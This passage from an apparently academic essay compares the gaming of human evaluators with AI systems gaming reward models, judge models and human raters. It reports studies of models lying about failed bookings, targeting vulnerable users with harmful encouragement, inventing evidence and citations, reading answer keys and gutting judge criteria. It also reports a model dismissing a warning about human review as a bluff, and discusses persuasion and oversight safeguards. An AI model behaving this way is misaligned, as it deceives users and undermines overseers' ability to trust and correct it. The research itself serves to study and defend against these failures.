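The advice to use a lower weight assumes that the evaluator has no interest in k, but sometimes she does. For example, a laboratory head who is good at winning over a committee may also be good at winning over recruits and donors, and the foundation may want that.

Frankel and Kartik work out when this reverses their advice. Suppose the evaluator wants to match her verdict to a mixture of quality and gaming ability, which are uncorrelated. In the simplified model, she should commit to a lower weight than the responsive one if gaming ability makes up less than about 38% of the mixture. If it makes up more, she should commit to a higher weight, because inflation then contains information she wants.

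*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found a case where higher stakes did make exam scores more informative. Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, originally measured the quality of high schools and mattered little to the students who took it. Between 2009 and 2017, selective federal universities replaced their own entrance exams with the ENEM at different times, so similar students faced very different stakes on the same exam depending on their state and year.

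When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school students widened by roughly 10%. Students at private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation made especially large gains, which looks like gaming. But the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed in college and graduated. The correlations rose by roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the outcome, and rose even among students on the same college programmes. The private school students had improved across a wide range of skills, including ones that matter at university. Results for earnings were inconclusive because the students were too early in their careers.

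So effort that people call gaming can carry useful information. This is probably less true of flattering a committee member, which teaches an applicant about that person's tastes, than of preparing for a broad exam, which teaches a student some mathematics. Still, whether the effort is worthless depends on the job, and someone judging diplomats might reasonably give credit for charm.

How a verdict is turned into a reward can also affect gaming. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, ask when making a metric harder to game reduces gaming. If the metric sets a price, such as a salary based on an appraisal or the terms of a loan, a partial improvement can increase gaming, because the market's trust in the metric rises faster than the opportunities to game it fall. This happens when gaming accounts for most of the variation in the metric. If the metric instead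 allocates a fixed number of places by rank, as when a committee awards ten grants, the improvement never increases gaming in their model. Neither result depends on who or what produces the score.

### Influence activities

In the signalling model, gaming does harm mainly through the evaluator's errors. Economists who study firms have put at least as much emphasis on the resources used up by the gaming itself. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made this argument in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990).

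Milgrom and Roberts start from an old puzzle about why firms don't absorb all their suppliers and customers, since a central authority could in principle coordinate everything. Part of their answer is that when central decision-makers have discretion, employees lobby them for their own benefit. The resulting "influence costs" include the effort people put into lobbying, the damage when they succeed, and the cost of whatever the organization does to limit the lobbying.

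Suppose a manager has to choose one of three equally good employees for a desirable post. Each spends two weeks building a case, arranging praise from colleagues and dropping in to talk. The manager recognizes the lobbying, ignores it and picks one fairly. Her decision is as good as it could have been, but the firm has lost six weeks of work. She could refuse to listen to anyone, but employees often have information she needs, and those who know most about a decision tend to have a stake in it.

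She can also give up some of her discretion. If the choice matters a great deal to the employees and very little to the firm, promoting whoever has been there longest may be better than judging carefully, because nobody can gain years of service by lobbying. For a decision that matters a great deal to the firm, such as who runs its largest factory, the harm from choosing by seniority would outweigh the six weeks saved.

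Influence activities fit P3 well, since a reward for the verdict has drawn effort away from the goal. They also give the two-phenomena view some support, because lobbying can do harm even when the manager never makes a mistake, whereas a bad count does its harm by giving bad results. But wasted effort isn't unique to human evaluators. In the signalling model with v = 0, applicants wasted effort on a committee that saw their quality exactly, and they would do the same with a well-calibrated formula. Milgrom and Roberts's manager differs because she can still change her mind, so people continue to have a reason to lobby her.

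### Yes men

Agreeing with the boss is perhaps the best-known way of exploiting one. Canice Prendergast's 1993 article *A Theory of "Yes Men"* gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the boss being vain. A firm wants a worker to investigate something and report what he finds, but it has no objective way to check his work, so it can only compare his report with what his manager thinks. If it pays him for agreement, he has a reason to investigate, because the truth is a decent guide to her opinion, but he also has a reason to find out her opinion directly.

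An example with invented numbers shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a project's value has mean 0 and variance 1. The manager has an estimate of it, and the worker's investigation gives him another. The errors in the two estimates are independent, and each has variance 1. If he knows nothing about her estimate, his best guess at it is half his own. If he reports that guess, she can double it and recover everything he learned.

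Now suppose he picks up a hint of her opinion, again with an error of variance 1. His best guess of her opinion becomes 0.2 times his finding plus 0.6 times the hint. The manager knows he does this, so she can subtract the part of the report that echoes her own view. But she can't subtract his misreading of it, because she doesn't know what he thought she meant. What remains is as informative as an investigation with an error of variance 10. The variance of her uncertainty about the project would be 0.5 with no report, 0.33 with an honest report, and 0.48 with his.

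She has the same problem the committee had with Ann and Ben. She knows about the gaming and corrects for it perfectly, but the information is still lost. Prendergast concludes that the firm faces a trade-off between effort and honesty. Paying more for agreement makes the worker try harder but also conform more, so the firm may prefer weak incentives, or none.

A formula can have the same weakness. Suppose a teacher marks an exam against an answer key that contains some mistakes, and a student has seen part of the key. He will do best by copying the mistakes he saw, and his answers will then be a worse measure of what he knows. Because the key is a precise metric and not a human evaluator, this favours the one-phenomenon view, although a student can pick up hints far less easily from a key that is locked away than an employee can from a manager who talks about her work all day.

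### Promises that a court can't enforce

In each of these cases the people being evaluated cheat, but when the judgment is subjective, the evaluator can cheat too. An employer who promises a bonus for good work can decide at the end of the year that the work wasn't very good, and the employee can't prove otherwise in court. If the bonus depended on units sold, the employee could produce the sales records.

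*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, a 1994 article by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy, models a firm that can reward an employee using both an objective measure and a subjective judgment. The objective measure is enforceable but distorted, because some of the effort that raises it does nothing for the firm. The subjective judgment captures what the firm wants, but the employee has to trust the firm to pay. The firm keeps its word only if the future value of that trust exceeds the bonus it could save by lying.

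Suppose the bonus is 10, and honest judgment earns the firm 3 a year more than the objective measure alone. At an interest rate of 20%, keeping employees' trust is worth 3 / 0.2, or 15, so the firm pays the bonus. If a better objective measure cuts the advantage of honest judgment to 1 a year, that trust is worth only 5. The firm would then rather keep the 10, and employees who can work this out stop believing the promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that a good enough objective measure can make every subjective bonus impossible to sustain, including ones that would have worked perfectly without it.

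The two kinds of measure can also complement each other. If the firm pays 6 of the 10 through the objective measure and leaves 4 to judgment, trust worth 5 is enough to make the firm keep its word. In some cases a combination is profitable even though neither measure would be alone.

This complicates the advice to replace numbers with discretion, because the two aren't simply alternatives. It also supports the two-phenomena view more clearly than anything in the signalling model does. An evaluator can misreport a verdict that only she can see, an option that a clerk counting papers in public doesn't have. But the difference depends on whether outsiders can check the verdict, so the owner of a secret formula could misreport its result too.

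### Trusting one applicant more than the rest

A human evaluator may be worse off than the signalling model allows in one respect. The model's committee puts the same weight on everyone's signal and applicants can change only the signal, but a real applicant can also try to change the weight. If Ben persuades a committee member over several years that he is the one person who never exaggerates, she will credit him with the full 2.77 he signals instead of 0.59. She may still discount everyone else correctly and believe she is hard to fool.

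Any evaluator that learns whom to believe, whether a person or a formula, creates a reason to fake trustworthiness. An online shop's formula might give more weight to claims from long-established sellers, and a seller could behave well for years in order to cheat once. The program that played the trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment did much the same to people. A formula that treats all applicants alike has no personal trust to win, but many formulas don't treat everyone alike, so this doesn't seem to be a difference in kind between formulas and human evaluators.

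P1 therefore holds in a modified form. Neither a human evaluator nor a formula with an attentive owner is a fixed rule, because the evaluator can revise her verdicts in response to gaming and the owner can revise the formula. In both cases, gaming continues as long as applicants can predict roughly how much a better impression will help them. An evaluator could stop the gaming by becoming unpredictable, but honest applicants would then have no idea what she wanted.

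## AI systems trained on human or model approval

Companies that build chatbots face the grant committee's problem on a much larger scale. They want useful answers, but "useful" is about as vague as "promising", so they ask people which answers are better and train the system on their choices. Unlike with grant applicants, researchers can train copies of the same AI system against a person's judgment, a written rule or another AI model, and compare what each copy learns to exploit.

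### Two evaluators to game

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the better of two outputs for the same request. A reward model, typically a language model adapted to produce a score instead of text, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the system until the reward model gives its outputs high scores. OpenAI used an early version of this method to train its robot hand, which only appeared to grasp its object.

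Developers use a reward model because training needs far more ratings than they can afford to buy from people. The reward model can then score an answer too highly because it mispredicts how people would rate it, or because people would overrate it themselves. Suppose an answer deserves a 4, but people would give it a 6 because it sounds confident, and the reward model gives it a 9 because it is also very long. The reward model's error adds three points and the people's error adds two. A rater who looks at the answer will catch the reward model's error, which the developer can then correct, but she will miss the other error because she makes it herself.

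Only those two points resemble flattery. An experiment in which a system exploits its reward model therefore shows Goodharting, but not necessarily against a human evaluator.

### Fooling the reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the gap between a reward model and the judgments it learns from. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score.

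The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score from the small reward model continued to climb. One of their two optimization methods was best-of-n, in which the system writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite, much as a committee funds the highest-rated of n proposals. For best-of-n, the gold score R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the system would normally write, and d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly further selection undoes the improvement.

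With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives a gold score of about 0.75 for the best of 6 answers, about 1 for the best of 150, and about 0.75 again for the best of 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, their other method, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

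This is worse than the result for the committee with honest applicants, where the winner kept improving as more people applied. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, bell-curve errors like that committee's can't make the true score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimization produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

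Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did, but they tested only two sizes.

No human judged anything in these tests, so the tests can't show whether optimization fools people. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also thought their systems were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that stronger systems might not follow the formulas. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

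### Misleading the people who judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard training can produce models that mislead people, and paid people to check the models' outputs. Earlier researchers had mostly studied systems deliberately built or instructed to mislead.

In a reading task, a system chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the system before or after RLHF.

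| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

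Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing when there are only two answers to choose from. In each case, at least 71% of evaluators made more errors after the system was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results. The evaluators didn't become careless either, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained system and wrote slightly more tests.

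In the reading task, both the untrained and trained systems invented evidence, but the trained system's inventions were more convincing. One of its answers included made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained system also argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the untrained one sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

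Wen and colleagues also trained systems with correctness as the reward. These systems gave more correct answers and, when wrong, misled people far less often. Since only the reward differed, the misleading behaviour seems to come from rewarding an imperfect stand-in for correctness. This is evidence for P3, the premise that reward for a verdict draws effort into the gap between verdict and goal.

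In the programming experiment, the researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched people check programs and found that each person wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. They then rewarded the system whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in a standard set. This metric doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it is as precise as the pay scheme for the programmer who writes code to recognize the tests. The result therefore fits poorly with the popular view that people game precise metrics technically and vague ones socially.

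Even so, the system became better at fooling people. Its incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although it had not been trained on those tests. Before training, its incorrect programs typically failed the evaluator's first test. In one example, the trained system's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the standard test set, while the untrained system's program passed 58.3% of that set.

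People were probably applying roughly the same rule as the training reward. The two-test rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). A system that learned to get past the rule therefore also learned to get past people, without any information about their tastes or moods. In V = J(e, s), it changed the evidence e but not the evaluator's state of mind s.

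The trained system's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This led evaluators to read the code less and run tests more, which is where they were easiest to fool. The untidiness may have been a side effect rather than an attempt to hide something, because the two-test rule gave the system no reward for hiding anything.

These were small systems with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The evaluators were also in a hurry, and people with more time would presumably catch more. But developers who collect ratings in bulk usually pay for only a few minutes per rating.

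### Users who differ in how easy they are to please

Unlike paid raters, users tell the system about themselves, so a system trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can learn which kind of person rewards which kind of answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training.

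The study used four kinds of conversation, each with some bad behaviour that would earn better feedback. In one, the system tried and failed to book a ticket for a user. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the attempt, so the system learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues' model includes a similar case, in which an error message is hidden, but here a system learned to hide the error through training. In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the system learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

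In a further test, only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. Their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The system learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when their backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in the text distinguished them from the other users.

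A grant applicant who finds out which ideas each committee member likes is doing something similar. Williams and colleagues observe that a system normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Hiding the committee members' names would limit the applicant in the same way, but anonymity wouldn't have protected the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, whose habits were alike.

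The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when these made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the system switched from lying about the booking to suggesting that the user might not want to travel after all, which is harder to recognize as misconduct. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the manipulative systems, and none at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

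The users in this study were also language models, mostly copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the experiment shows a system exploiting simulated people whose weaknesses the researchers had written. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of real users to give feedback like this, which seems plausible. They regard an experiment on real users as costly and possibly unethical. It remains unknown how often a deployed system would find such users and how far it would exploit them.

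### Sycophancy and invented references

In this field, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the research on it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that optimizing against models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Prendergast's theory of yes men predicts a similar result.

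The best-known case in a widely used product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The withdrawal shows that the problem reached the public, but not which part of the training caused it. In other studies from 2025, models reportedly complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time and supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. Some of this behavior, such as following absurd medical instructions, may be obedience rather than an attempt to please the user.

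Naboulsi (2026) runs into the same difficulty in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available language models. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and others had been trained further as useful assistants. An answer with references looks well supported to anyone who doesn't look them up, so a fake reference is a good way to game that person's verdict.

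When the prompt asked for citations, the share of the assistants' answers containing at least one invented reference rose from 34% to 74%. In the base models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, mostly because they stopped citing anything. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. After Naboulsi added three more models, the assistants' results were nearly the same, but one of the new models was a base model that behaved like an assistant.

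Naboulsi also built a crude evaluator that used only surface features of the citations and never checked whether they existed. It preferred the assistants' answers to the base models' 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance, so the evaluator was rewarding the number of citations, much as a committee might count an applicant's papers. An evaluator in a hurry can replace a vague standard like "well supported" with a count without noticing.

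The study doesn't establish that training on approval taught the assistants to invent references. Naboulsi points out that a model that follows instructions but can't check its sources would also invent references when asked for some. He had predicted that invention would increase most for obscure works, where the incentive to invent is strongest, but it didn't. Most of the increase also appeared before any training on preferences, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. A language model did most of the checking, and only about 80% of the references it flagged as fabricated actually were. The study included none of the leading commercial systems.

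### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other language models. These judges apply standards such as "readable" or "successful", which are as vague as those a grant committee uses, but no person interprets them. Model judges can therefore help show whether social exploitation depends on the evaluator being human or on the standard being vague. Tricks that resemble flattery should stop working on a model in the first case and still work in the second.

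*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that automatically rewrite their own instructions to score higher with a judge model. The judge overrated code with sensible names, clean structure and helpful comments, and underweighted faults that would appear only when the code ran. A busy human reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied judges that read the record of an AI agent's work and decide whether it succeeded. An agent might politely assure a customer that everything is arranged when the booking never went through. In a customer-service test, a judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts when using general-purpose criteria and 11.5% when using criteria derived from past attempts with known outcomes. The difference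 is three attempts, so it is weak evidence that the new criteria help. The errors show that a judge model's verdict can differ from the goal, which is P2. They don't show that optimizing for the verdict leads agents to exploit the difference, because nobody had trained these agents to please the judge.

Wahi's cases do involve optimization, and many of them don't resemble flattery. In one, a program was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale, and it replaced the entire list of criteria with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge wrote text that contained no ratings, and other software filled in a 3 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the empty instructions as an improvement.

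In another case, agents achieved a 100% pass rate by reading answer keys left in their environment, although their true ability was 68%. In a third, a data pipeline had corrupted a reference answer, and the optimizer deleted correct legal compliance rules to match it.

| What raised the score | What it acted on | Would it work with a human judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy, well-commented code with hidden faults | The judge's reading | Probably, if she didn't run the code |
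| A polite report of a booking that failed | The judge's reading | Yes, if she couldn't check the booking |
| Deleted criteria, which led software to enter a 3 | The software that recorded ratings | Only if the software also filled in her missing ratings |
| A stolen answer key | Files in the agent's environment | Yes, but without changing her standards or mood |

These are one engineer's observations from fairly small sets of cases, mostly legal documents, and they don't show how common each problem is. They fit the earlier conclusion that what an optimizer can access determines its method. An optimizer that could influence the judge only through the text it read had to write something the judge would rate highly, while one that could change files or settings often had an easier option.

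Replacing the vague standard with a precise one wouldn't have removed the problem. Naboulsi cites an audit of 1,968 tasks with hand-written checking programs, which found that 16% could be exploited.

### Vagueness or humanity

Polish and confidence work on judge models too, so the kind of gaming that people call social doesn't require a human evaluator. It doesn't require a vague standard either, since Wen and colleagues trained a programming system against a precise rule and it ended up fooling people. Both findings favour the one-phenomenon view, because a trick learned against a rule can also work on a person, and one that works on a person can also work on a model.

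The working definition of social value extraction requires acting on people, which produces an odd result. An agent that wins a judge model's approval with a confident report of a failed booking has Goodharted, but it hasn't extracted anything socially. If a human supervisor approves the same report, the definition may apply, even though the mechanism is the same. The agent may wrong the supervisor and, as far as anyone knows, can't wrong a judge model, but that moral difference doesn't show that the gaming works differently.

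However, a judge model is a poor test of what happens without human influence. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and often from people's ratings as well, so a judge model may rate polished writing highly because people do. An evaluator that had learned nothing from people might have weaknesses that a flatterer wouldn't think to exploit. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries give some reason to take this possibility seriously, because they lost most of their advantage when swapped.

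Vagueness probably matters because it leaves gaps for the evaluator to fill. A judge told to reward "readable" code, without a definition, has to rely on whatever it has learned to associate with the word. For a model trained on human writing, that includes many human shortcuts. Spelling out the standard doesn't necessarily remove them. Wahi's team rewrote a judge's criteria over six rounds to bring it closer to the reference ratings, but the improvement levelled off. The only reliable gain came from controlling the order in which the judge produced its output.

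### Whether a system has any idea of its raters

An applicant who flatters a committee member has some idea of what she likes and how she will react. None of these experiments establishes that an AI system has a comparable understanding of its raters. Goodharting doesn't require this understanding, but most definitions of deception and manipulation do. Whether a system has it also affects how the system is likely to behave with an unfamiliar kind of rater. A system that repeats whatever earned reward in the past should handle such a rater badly, whereas one that can work out what a rater will believe could adapt immediately.

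Naboulsi notes that a model may invent references without representing any difference between real and invented ones. In a small version of his study, he detected a signal associated with fabrication in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model. The more general truthfulness detector he had planned to rely on didn't work. Even a clear signal of this kind would show only that the model represents something about its reference, not that it predicts how a reader will judge that reference.

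Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their misleading programming system. It scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing (about 50%) on their own system. Their system may have had no awareness of its errors, or a kind that the detector couldn't recognize. In either case, the result suggests that a method that catches deliberately trained deception may miss deception that training produces unintentionally.

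Written reasoning seems more revealing. When Williams and colleagues let a trained system reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often expressed willingness to manipulate her for her benefit. But a language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and the researchers decline to draw firm conclusions about intent. The system's targeting of vulnerable users doesn't establish intent either, because it could have learned which replies succeed when certain phrases appear in a user's background, without any concept of gullibility.

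The most suggestive case involves o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post, describes how researchers tested versions of o3 from different stages of training. In one task, a hint indicated that odd numbers would earn reward, contrary to the instructions. A version from late in training followed the hint more often than an earlier version or the released model. It decoded the hint even when the researchers wrote it in a deliberately obscure programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after they told it that this would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning.

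In some of those cases, the model dismissed the warning as a bluff in its reasoning: "So they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review." This reads like a theory about the testers' intentions, and the task had a perfectly precise metric. The model also followed the hint less when the researchers stated a higher chance of an audit, and not at all when they renamed the reward as a cost. It was responding to a description of how someone would evaluate it, without any new training on that description.

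One of the researchers nevertheless says "we can't tell what it is" about the model's motive. The model might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and its reasoning is so long and convoluted that it supports nearly any interpretation. A commenter replied that a model with a hidden long-term plan would be unlikely to expose itself over such a trivial trick. The researcher wasn't persuaded, because developers rarely respond to this sort of misbehaviour by retraining a model from scratch, and a model might have worked that out.

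Naboulsi also quotes an August 2026 post by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, who deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to reward hacking. They found reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes, although the model scored no worse than before on many standard tests. So a system can produce a lot of text about its evaluators when training encourages it. The systems that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators did so without such text, and nobody had set out to encourage it in them.

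A more direct experiment would train a system with one kind of rater and then describe a different kind to it, such as someone who distrusts statistics but never runs code. If the system immediately stopped inventing figures and focused on code that only looked right, the change would be hard to explain unless the system had some model of the rater. If it kept inventing figures, it would look more like the robot hand, which held a pose that had worked before.

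## Choosing safeguards when an AI system can persuade its overseers

A safeguard that works against an AI system that flatters clumsily may not work against one that flatters skillfully, so the choice of safeguard depends partly on how persuasive AI systems have become. The systems that misled paid evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were small. Larger ones can now be more persuasive than people who argue or raise money for a living, at least in text.

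### Measured persuasive ability

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

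The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The best amateurs came from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

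| Persuaders | Number | Points of agreement gained over the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best amateurs from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed the gap slightly, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

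In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave on average about 21 pence more after talking to an AI and about 7 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is somewhat reassuring in politics but less so in oversight, because an overseer who is misled only briefly may still approve something she can't undo.

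The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than a coached debater, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

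This gives some support to the one-phenomenon view. If people treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, they are unknowingly applying something close to a count, much like the crude evaluator in Naboulsi's study that rewarded citations. But Hackenburg and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as that a persuader who makes 37 claims has more chances to make the one that matters to a particular listener.

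A system may not need detailed knowledge of its overseer to be persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports conflicting evidence on tailoring messages to individuals. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a larger one found only small effects.

### From strangers to trained overseers

The participants were survey volunteers discussing policies, on which reasonable people disagree. Someone who oversees an AI system can often check what she is judging. If the system claims a program works, she can run the program. She also knows she is dealing with an AI, she may have days instead of a median of 14 minutes, and doubting what she reads is part of her job.

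Knowledge seems to help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far the AI moved well-informed people. The researchers coached the persuaders but not the people being persuaded, so we don't know whether training would help someone resist.

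In other respects an overseer may be worse off than the volunteers. The AI systems in these experiments followed a prompt that told them to provide information. Nobody had trained them to persuade these particular participants, whereas reinforcement learning on an overseer's ratings would reinforce whatever persuades her. She may also need the system to explain work she couldn't have done herself, which leaves her less to check the explanation against. The results therefore don't measure how easily trained overseers can be persuaded, but they make it hard to assume that expertise in argument is enough protection.

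### What each view recommends

If social value extraction is Goodharting against a human evaluator, replacing a metric with human judgment only changes what training exploits. A developer who distrusts an automated test might ask people to approve programs instead, but training will then find programs that exploit the reviewers. The reviewers may still be harder to fool than the test, but human judges used to be protected partly by the time it took to persuade them. A human applicant has time to court only so many committee members, while an AI system can write at length to thousands of reviewers at once.

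A defender of the two-phenomena view can reply that other people can help, warn or replace a human evaluator while the AI is still trying to persuade her, so she isn't a fixed target.

Of these, warnings have the weakest support. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Replacing a committee member works well against an applicant who has spent a year winning her over, but it helps less against a method that works on nearly everybody. The AI significantly outperformed human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. Help looks more promising, because the limits on length and speed reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. Grant committees already do something like this when they set a page limit. It is only a partial remedy, since it still leaves the AI as persuasive as a coached world-class debater.

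The reply also assumes that a person is doing the evaluating, but in much of the training that uses human feedback, a reward model stands in for that person. A warning about flattery halfway through a run can help a person but not a reward model, whose weaknesses remain until a developer retrains it. The reply is therefore stronger when applied to a person's decision about whether to release a finished system than to the ratings that shaped it. In both cases, a safeguard for AI oversight has to work even when the system can try to persuade the evaluator.

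### Less pressure on the verdict

One option is to limit how strongly the system is optimized for a favorable verdict. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose and then fell as optimization continued, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have kept all of the gain. But the peak is hard to find without a true score to measure.

Another way to limit optimization is to stop always choosing the top-rated option. Under quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, a system picks at random from the top fraction of what it would ordinarily produce. Suppose a committee has 1,000 proposals, one of which is a fake so convincing that it gets the highest rating. A committee that funds the top-rated proposal will always fund the fake, while one that picks at random from the top 100 will fund it 1% of the time.

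Choosing at random from the top proposals lowers expected quality in the ordinary case, when proposals are honest. In the earlier bell-curve model, where quality and error vary equally, the highest-rated of 1,000 proposals has an expected quality of about 2.3, compared with about 1.2 for a random choice from the top 100.

Limiting optimization protects against gamed formulas and gamed people in the same way, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who gives the ratings. But it works only if fakes are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 proposals are convincing fakes that outscore everything else, the top 100 will all be fakes. Limiting optimization is therefore best at preventing accidents and weakest against a system that always writes persuasively.

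### Approving one step at a time

A developer can also limit how far ahead the optimization reaches. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gaming that takes one action from gaming that takes several. A flattering sentence takes one action, while the department that hosts a year of dinners to do better in later grant rounds needs several, because the dinners bring no benefit until the committee next meets.

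In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose actions that maximize

reward now + expected reward later

Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it maximizes

reward now + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be. The system can still learn to follow long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

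Suppose each dinner loses the department 1 point for effort and gains it 3 points in the next round. An ordinary learner gets 2 points overall and keeps hosting. Under MONA, the later 3 points don't count, and an overseer who sees no research value in a dinner gives it 0, so hosting comes to −1 and the department stops. If the overseer enjoys the dinners and gives each one 2, hosting comes to +1 and the department keeps hosting, because it has influenced the approval.

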